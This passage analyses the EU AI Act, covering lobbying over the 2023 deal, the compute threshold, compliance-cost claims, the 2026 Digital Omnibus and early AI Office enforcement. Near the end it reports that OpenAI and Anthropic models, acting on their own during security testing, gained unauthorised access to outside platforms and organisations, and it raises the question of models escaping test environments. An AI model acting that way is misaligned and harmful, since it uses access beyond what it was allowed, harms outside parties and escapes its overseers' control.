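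Hacker thought the deal did too little of this and wanted safety duties for smaller models as well. He put the cost of compliance at about 1 per cent of development costs, an estimate by The Future Society that his statement of 9 December links to (Hacker, 2023).

The argument about shifting costs is sound but has limits. Rules for model developers can give an SME the documentation it needs and spare it some testing, but the SME still needs the quality management system behind the €300,000 figure. The argument also applies to developers of any size, since a small provider that supplies no documentation causes its customers the same trouble as a large one. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's exemption for smaller developers protects its members but does not follow from its main argument. The deal was more consistent because it required documentation from providers of all general-purpose models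 except many open-source ones.

DIGITALEUROPE and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance both wanted developers to give information to the companies using their models, but they disagreed about how much the law should do to ensure it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities among themselves. That works well between firms of similar strength, but a small software company negotiating with Google or Microsoft may have to accept whatever terms it gets. The Alliance was aware of this, and in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* it welcomed the model contract clauses that the deal would offer small firms for such negotiations.

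The Alliance was pleased with the deal overall, including the sandboxes, the technical guidance for SMEs and the strict regulation of models above 10^25 FLOP. It did not get everything it had asked for, because the deal included no outside assessment of models and made computing power the only automatic threshold. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reports that the Commission could add further models to the strictly regulated tier based on user numbers, including a figure of 10,000 registered business users.

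The two associations held similar views on other matters. Both supported regulating applications according to risk and feared that heavy rules would hold back European model developers. Before the deal, the Alliance had warned that up to 58 per cent of AI systems might count as high-risk under the original definition, nearly six times the Commission's assumption, though it cited only unnamed "researchers". Grün cautioned that the EU was introducing "a large number of new regulations overall" and might again prevent innovation. DIGITALEUROPE raised the same worry when it mentioned the Data Act.

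### How many developers the upper tier covered

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance estimated that the 10^25 threshold "likely includes only three US-based companies right now", without naming them. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thought that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above it, although Google had not published the figure for its new Gemini model. The experts Deutsch cited also named only GPT-4. The Commission's answers, in the copy from EuPC, also list Gemini as "likely" above it, and Hacker allowed for one or two more.

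Later estimates support the Alliance. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 and Inflection-2 at 1 × 10^25. Google had announced Gemini on 6 December. Inflection AI had announced in *Inflection-2* (2023), on 22 November, that the model had finished training. All three developers, OpenAI, Google and Inflection AI, were American. The count is uncertain because Inflection-2 was at the threshold and the other two estimates are rough.

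No European developer appeared in any of these counts, so European companies faced only the lighter duties at first, or fewer still if they released their models as open source. Deutsch reported that Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state, said Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls for now because it was still in the research and development phase. This was a weak reason, since Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B two days after the deal, as Hacker noted in Verfassungsblog. The model's small size and open-source release were better reasons to expect that the controls would not apply.

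Given these counts, it is hard to argue that the upper tier immediately threatened European developers. But DIGITALEUROPE's letter was concerned with what would happen as those developers grew, which the counts don't show. A fixed threshold covers more companies as training runs get larger. By August 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) listed eight models from seven developers above the threshold, including Mistral Large.

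### Groups that found the deal too weak

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, disagreed most directly with DIGITALEUROPE about models. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), BEUC objected that the deal did not require independent audits of the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, criticised "an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate" and regretted that virtual assistants and AI-powered toys would go largely unregulated, but she welcomed consumers' ability to go to court as a group. BEUC and the Alliance of small technology firms wanted much the same outside checks on large models, for different reasons.

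AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated decisions on society, was more positive about this part of the deal. In the organisation's *AI Act deal*, executive director Matthias Spielkamp welcomed the decision not to leave large models to self-regulation, but called the provisions "rather minimal". In *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), Philip Fox of the Berlin think tank KIRA also considered binding rules the right step, but saw gaps in them.

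Other groups were mainly concerned with state surveillance. *EU AI Act* (2023), by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticised the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition in public, which let police search for certain victims and suspects and try to prevent terror attacks. The ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and schools but not policing or borders. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued that a facial recognition ban with three exceptions was "a guidebook" for using the technology. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International also wanted a full ban, and objected in the organisation's *EU* that European companies could still export AI systems that would be illegal in the EU.

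Much of the criticism from industry and civil society was about different parts of the law, so the fact that both sides objected doesn't necessarily mean the negotiators had found a middle way. A company could find the model rules too strict but have no complaint about the police exceptions, while EDRi could object to those exceptions without finding the model rules too strict.

| Body | Main objection | View of the foundation-model rules |
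|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe | Speed over quality; departure from the risk-based approach | Too strict |
| DOT Europe | Departure from the risk-based approach | Critical of regulating technology |
| Bitkom | Regulation of models regardless of use | Too strict and too rigid |
| BusinessEurope | Rushed deal, legal uncertainty | None stated |
| AmCham EU | Issues left to technical meetings | None stated |
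| European AI Forum | Separation of models into two tiers | Mixed |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Number of new EU rules overall | Welcomed for the largest models |
| BEUC | Gaps in consumer protection | Too weak |
| AlgorithmWatch | Developers' say over high-risk status | Welcome but minimal |
| EDRi | Exceptions for police surveillance | None stated |
| Access Now | Exceptions for police; high-risk exemption | None stated |
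| Amnesty International | No full facial recognition ban; exports | None stated |

### The exemption from high-risk status

Industry and civil society disagreed directly over one provision, the exemption from high-risk status. Under the deal, a system in one of the listed high-risk areas can avoid that status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of earlier human work, does not influence human decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. CCIA Europe counted the exemption among the deal's "welcome improvements". AlgorithmWatch called it a major loophole because developers "have a say in whether their systems count as high-risk", and EDRi also criticised giving developers this discretion.

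Access Now attributed the exemption to lobbying by industry and governments, and noted that Parliament's legal service had given a negative opinion on it. There is still a good case for some exemption. Software that only sorts job applications by date poses little danger, and making its developer pay for full compliance would protect nobody. The rule on profiling also keeps many of the more worrying systems, such as software that evaluates applicants' personal characteristics, in the high-risk category.

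The critics' better point is that a developer has a financial interest in finding that its system is not high-risk. A firm whose product qualifies avoids most of the costs behind the €300,000 estimate, which DIGITALEUROPE did not mention in its statement. According to the European AI & Society Fund, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe suggested that companies submit a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof that a system is not high-risk. This would give authorities something to check, but it would also bring back the paperwork DIGITALEUROPE had tried to avoid in October.

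## What became of the warnings, 2024 to December 2026

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024. DIGITALEUROPE's response that day, *We have a European AI rulebook. What do companies do now?* (2024), did not mention foundation models. In it, Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed having one set of rules instead of 27, but expected burdens that companies outside Europe would not have. She worried most about healthcare, where AI would count as high-risk. Two start-ups she named, Corti in Denmark and OnCompass in Hungary, were already expanding in the United States. They could serve American customers without complying with the Act, though it would still cover their European sales.

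For implementation, she also asked the EU to base its harmonised standards on the more than 100 global technical standards that already existed, set up an online portal where companies could check their risk category, and give the regulatory sandboxes enough money to handle every request. She wanted more private investment and coordinated tax incentives. She also asked the Commission and the governments to sort out overlaps between the Act and up to a dozen other laws. Missing standards and overlapping laws later became the main arguments for changing the Act.

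The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Developers in the systemic-risk tier

The upper tier stayed small at first. The drafters of the code of practice for GPAI providers assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an information site on the Act. One of them was probably European. Stanford's list of August 2024 had already included Mistral Large, and Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's data from April 2026, names Mistral alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Mistral also signed the code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's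 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

None of these companies appears to have published its compliance costs. The best available figure is still The Future Society's 2023 estimate of just under €1 million for a model at the 10^25 threshold. The think tank calculated this as 0.42 per cent of an investment that included buying all the chips. The European Commission uses a narrower measure and puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. Compliance would add between 1 and 5 per cent to that cost, still not enough to decide whether a company trains a model.

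DIGITALEUROPE's objection that the category would not be future-proof has held up better. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same, the strict duties will apply to smaller developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones.

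### Newer cost claims

Bonefeld-Dahl's March 2026 article put the initial cost for a 50-person firm with a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study, where it was the highest estimate for such a firm; the lowest was about €216,000.

The €320,000 figure also fits the industries in the article badly. Bonefeld-Dahl was writing about makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment, and argued that they already follow the world's strictest safety rules for their sectors. The figure is for a firm without a quality management system, but most established medical device makers already have one.

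The upper number comes from *European AI Standards*, a study that Kilian, Jäck and Ebel wrote in March 2025 for the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. In a note, Bonefeld-Dahl attributes three amounts to it: €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, so half of the "initial" cost would recur every year. She also expects up to €150,000 a year in additional running costs, so she either counts some costs twice or contradicts the €300,000 figure.

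The €150,000 is believable on its own, since doubling the salary in the 2021 study's maintenance cost of €71,400 a year gives about €134,000. The certification cost is harder to explain, because it is more than twice the 2021 study's allowance for all outside auditors, and most providers of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III can assess their own compliance.

The article's headline gives a cost of €31 billion, the same as the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 estimate, but Bonefeld-Dahl neither repeats nor explains the figure in the text. Two other numbers in the article, a 20 per cent fall in AI investment and a loss of up to 40 per cent of profits, also match the Center's. DIGITALEUROPE cited the Center for the fall in investment two months after the article, so the €31 billion almost certainly came from there too. The association had avoided such totals in its 2023 statement, but in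 2026 it repeated a forecast whose main flaw CEPS had explained in 2021.

In the text, Bonefeld-Dahl gives a different total, €3.3 billion a year, citing a 2025 DIGITALEUROPE brief. Over five years that would be €16.5 billion, about half the headline figure. The annual figure cannot be a measurement of the Act's full cost, because the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply. It equals the €150,000 running cost for 22,000 firms. Whether that is plausible depends mostly on how many firms will provide high-risk systems.

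The same brief puts the annual cost of EU cybersecurity laws at €60.2 billion and of the Data Act's data-sharing rules at €235 million. By the association's figures, the AI Act accounts for about 5 per cent of the combined cost of the three, and the Data Act, which Bonefeld-Dahl had singled out as an extra burden in December 2023, costs the least.

Her examples are more useful than her totals. One manufacturer's machines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require. This is a real loss, and the list of requirements was long. But if the camera mistook a worker for an animal, the machine could injure someone, so it is reasonable to require evidence that the camera works. One item on the list, the data protection impact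 assessment, also comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act.

In her other example, employees of a car company create 300 small AI apps a week, and she fears each could count as a new generative model and need its own documentation. This example is less convincing, because an app that uses a model is not normally a model itself. The boundary is less clear when a company retrains the model for its own purposes.

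### Overlapping laws and evidence from companies

The complaint about overlaps has support from outside the industry. Graux, Garstka and colleagues examined the problem for Parliament's industry committee in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (October 2025). They found that many of the obligations were reasonable on their own but together often produced duplicate, inconsistent or unclear requirements. For example, a company may have to assess the same system's effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and on data protection under the GDPR, with different procedures and supervisors. An AI provider can also fall under the Data Act, and Graux and colleagues called the combined load "significant".

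They thought these burdens might hit small European firms harder than multinationals, many of which have their headquarters outside the EU and can absorb the cost more easily. Bonefeld-Dahl had said something similar in 2023 about small software companies and the accumulation of new laws. But they proposed only modest short-term remedies, which were joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition so that one assessment could count under two laws.

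The best evidence of how companies were reacting is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. Companies broadly supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach, but struggled to classify their systems and to work out who was responsible for what. Reported effects included avoiding AI or high-risk products, longer development times and sceptical investors. Some companies considered deliberate non-compliance, while others saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

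The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how common each of these reactions is. The study is also not fully independent of the cost claims, since the German AI Association supported it and Kilian co-wrote the study behind the €600,000 figure. No survey in 2025 could have measured the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because nobody had to comply yet. The interviews do show that some companies were changing their plans in advance.

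### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package to simplify EU digital laws. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called the package "a first concrete step" towards keeping European leadership in AI within reach. Three months later, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked legislators to postpone the high-risk duties quickly, because standards would not be ready and the enforcement structures were incomplete. It also asked for a separate debate about the Act's structure, and warned that using the deadline to push through a lightly amended text would be "a historic mistake".

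The legislators kept the delay and the substantive changes in one package. They failed to reach an agreement on 28 April 2026 but did so on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The table compares the original dates with the new ones.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
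| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE asked for at least 48 months before the Act applied. Makers of regulated products now have 48 months from its entry into force, and providers of systems for the uses in Annex III have 40. The association was right when it said in March 2024 that companies could not prepare properly without standards. But the delay to the sandboxes hurts the small firms DIGITALEUROPE wanted to help, because the sandboxes were among the main forms of support in the 2023 deal.

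The largest substantive change was for machinery. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. For medical devices, toys, lifts and other products, the omnibus only allows the Commission to limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI.

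DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), published on the day of the agreement, called the change for machinery "a major win" but said that medical technology had been left behind, although the Commission had proposed a solution for that sector in December. The association had lobbied for the machinery change, leading a letter from more than 50 industry groups. Bonefeld-Dahl summed up the result as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had called for simpler rules.

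It also claimed that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. That is too high, because €600,000 is the estimated cost of all compliance, and only part of that work duplicates existing rules. Manufacturers will also have to meet whatever AI requirements the Commission adds to the machinery rules. The phrase "double conformity assessment" is also an exaggeration, because the original Act let manufacturers check AI requirements within their sector's existing procedure, although they still had to satisfy two sets of requirements.

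Civil society groups objected to the changes. BEUC, the consumer organisation, criticised the omnibus for weakening key protections, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The organisations that Hacker and colleagues interviewed had warned against reopening the Act at all. Critics were also suspicious of industry's influence. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that the EU had made the chair of Siemens its AI envoy weeks after the company helped roll back the Act. Siemens was on DIGITALEUROPE's membership list in 2023.

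The delay means that people screened by software for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, a drawback DIGITALEUROPE did not discuss. Legislators also used the omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and to restore the compulsory registration of high-risk systems, so not all of it favoured industry.

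In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia blamed some of the Act's shortcomings on the rush to finish it before the 2024 European elections. This supports the complaints about haste that several industry groups made in December 2023. But the omnibus mostly repaired the high-risk rules, which the EU institutions had been discussing since 2021, and left the late additions on foundation models largely alone.

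### The foundation-model rules in force

The omnibus did not reduce the duties on developers of GPAI models. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the omnibus as neither a suspension of the Act nor a wholesale deregulation. The rules DIGITALEUROPE had attacked in 2023 therefore took effect on schedule, while legislators delayed the use-based rules it had supported in principle.

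By then the association had largely moved on, and its statements on the omnibus were mainly about manufacturers and medical technology. In an October interview headlined "Europe can't regulate its way to tech leadership" (Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE*, 2026), Bonefeld-Dahl stressed investment, public procurement, adoption and scale. The day before, Tech.eu had reported that Mistral was releasing a new model, which the company said significantly outperformed every US or European open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The 2023 letter had warned that the EU might regulate its new developers out of existence, but Mistral, the best-known of them, was still building large models 14 months after the duties began, although one company's success doesn't prove that the rules are harmless.

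Before August 2026, the AI Office held technical discussions with providers about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such discussions the office's "first tool of choice". If they are not enough, the office can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office is small for this job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

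The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

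Two incidents had made the requests more urgent. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models, acting on their own during security testing, had hacked into a popular platform for programmers, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to AFP's report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). These incidents count against DIGITALEUROPE's argument that risk depends mainly on how companies use a model, because they happened during the developers' own tests, where no customer could have prevented them.

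The lab incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since its duties apply mainly to models on the European market. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines, and to check providers' claims independently.

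The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. Under it, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).
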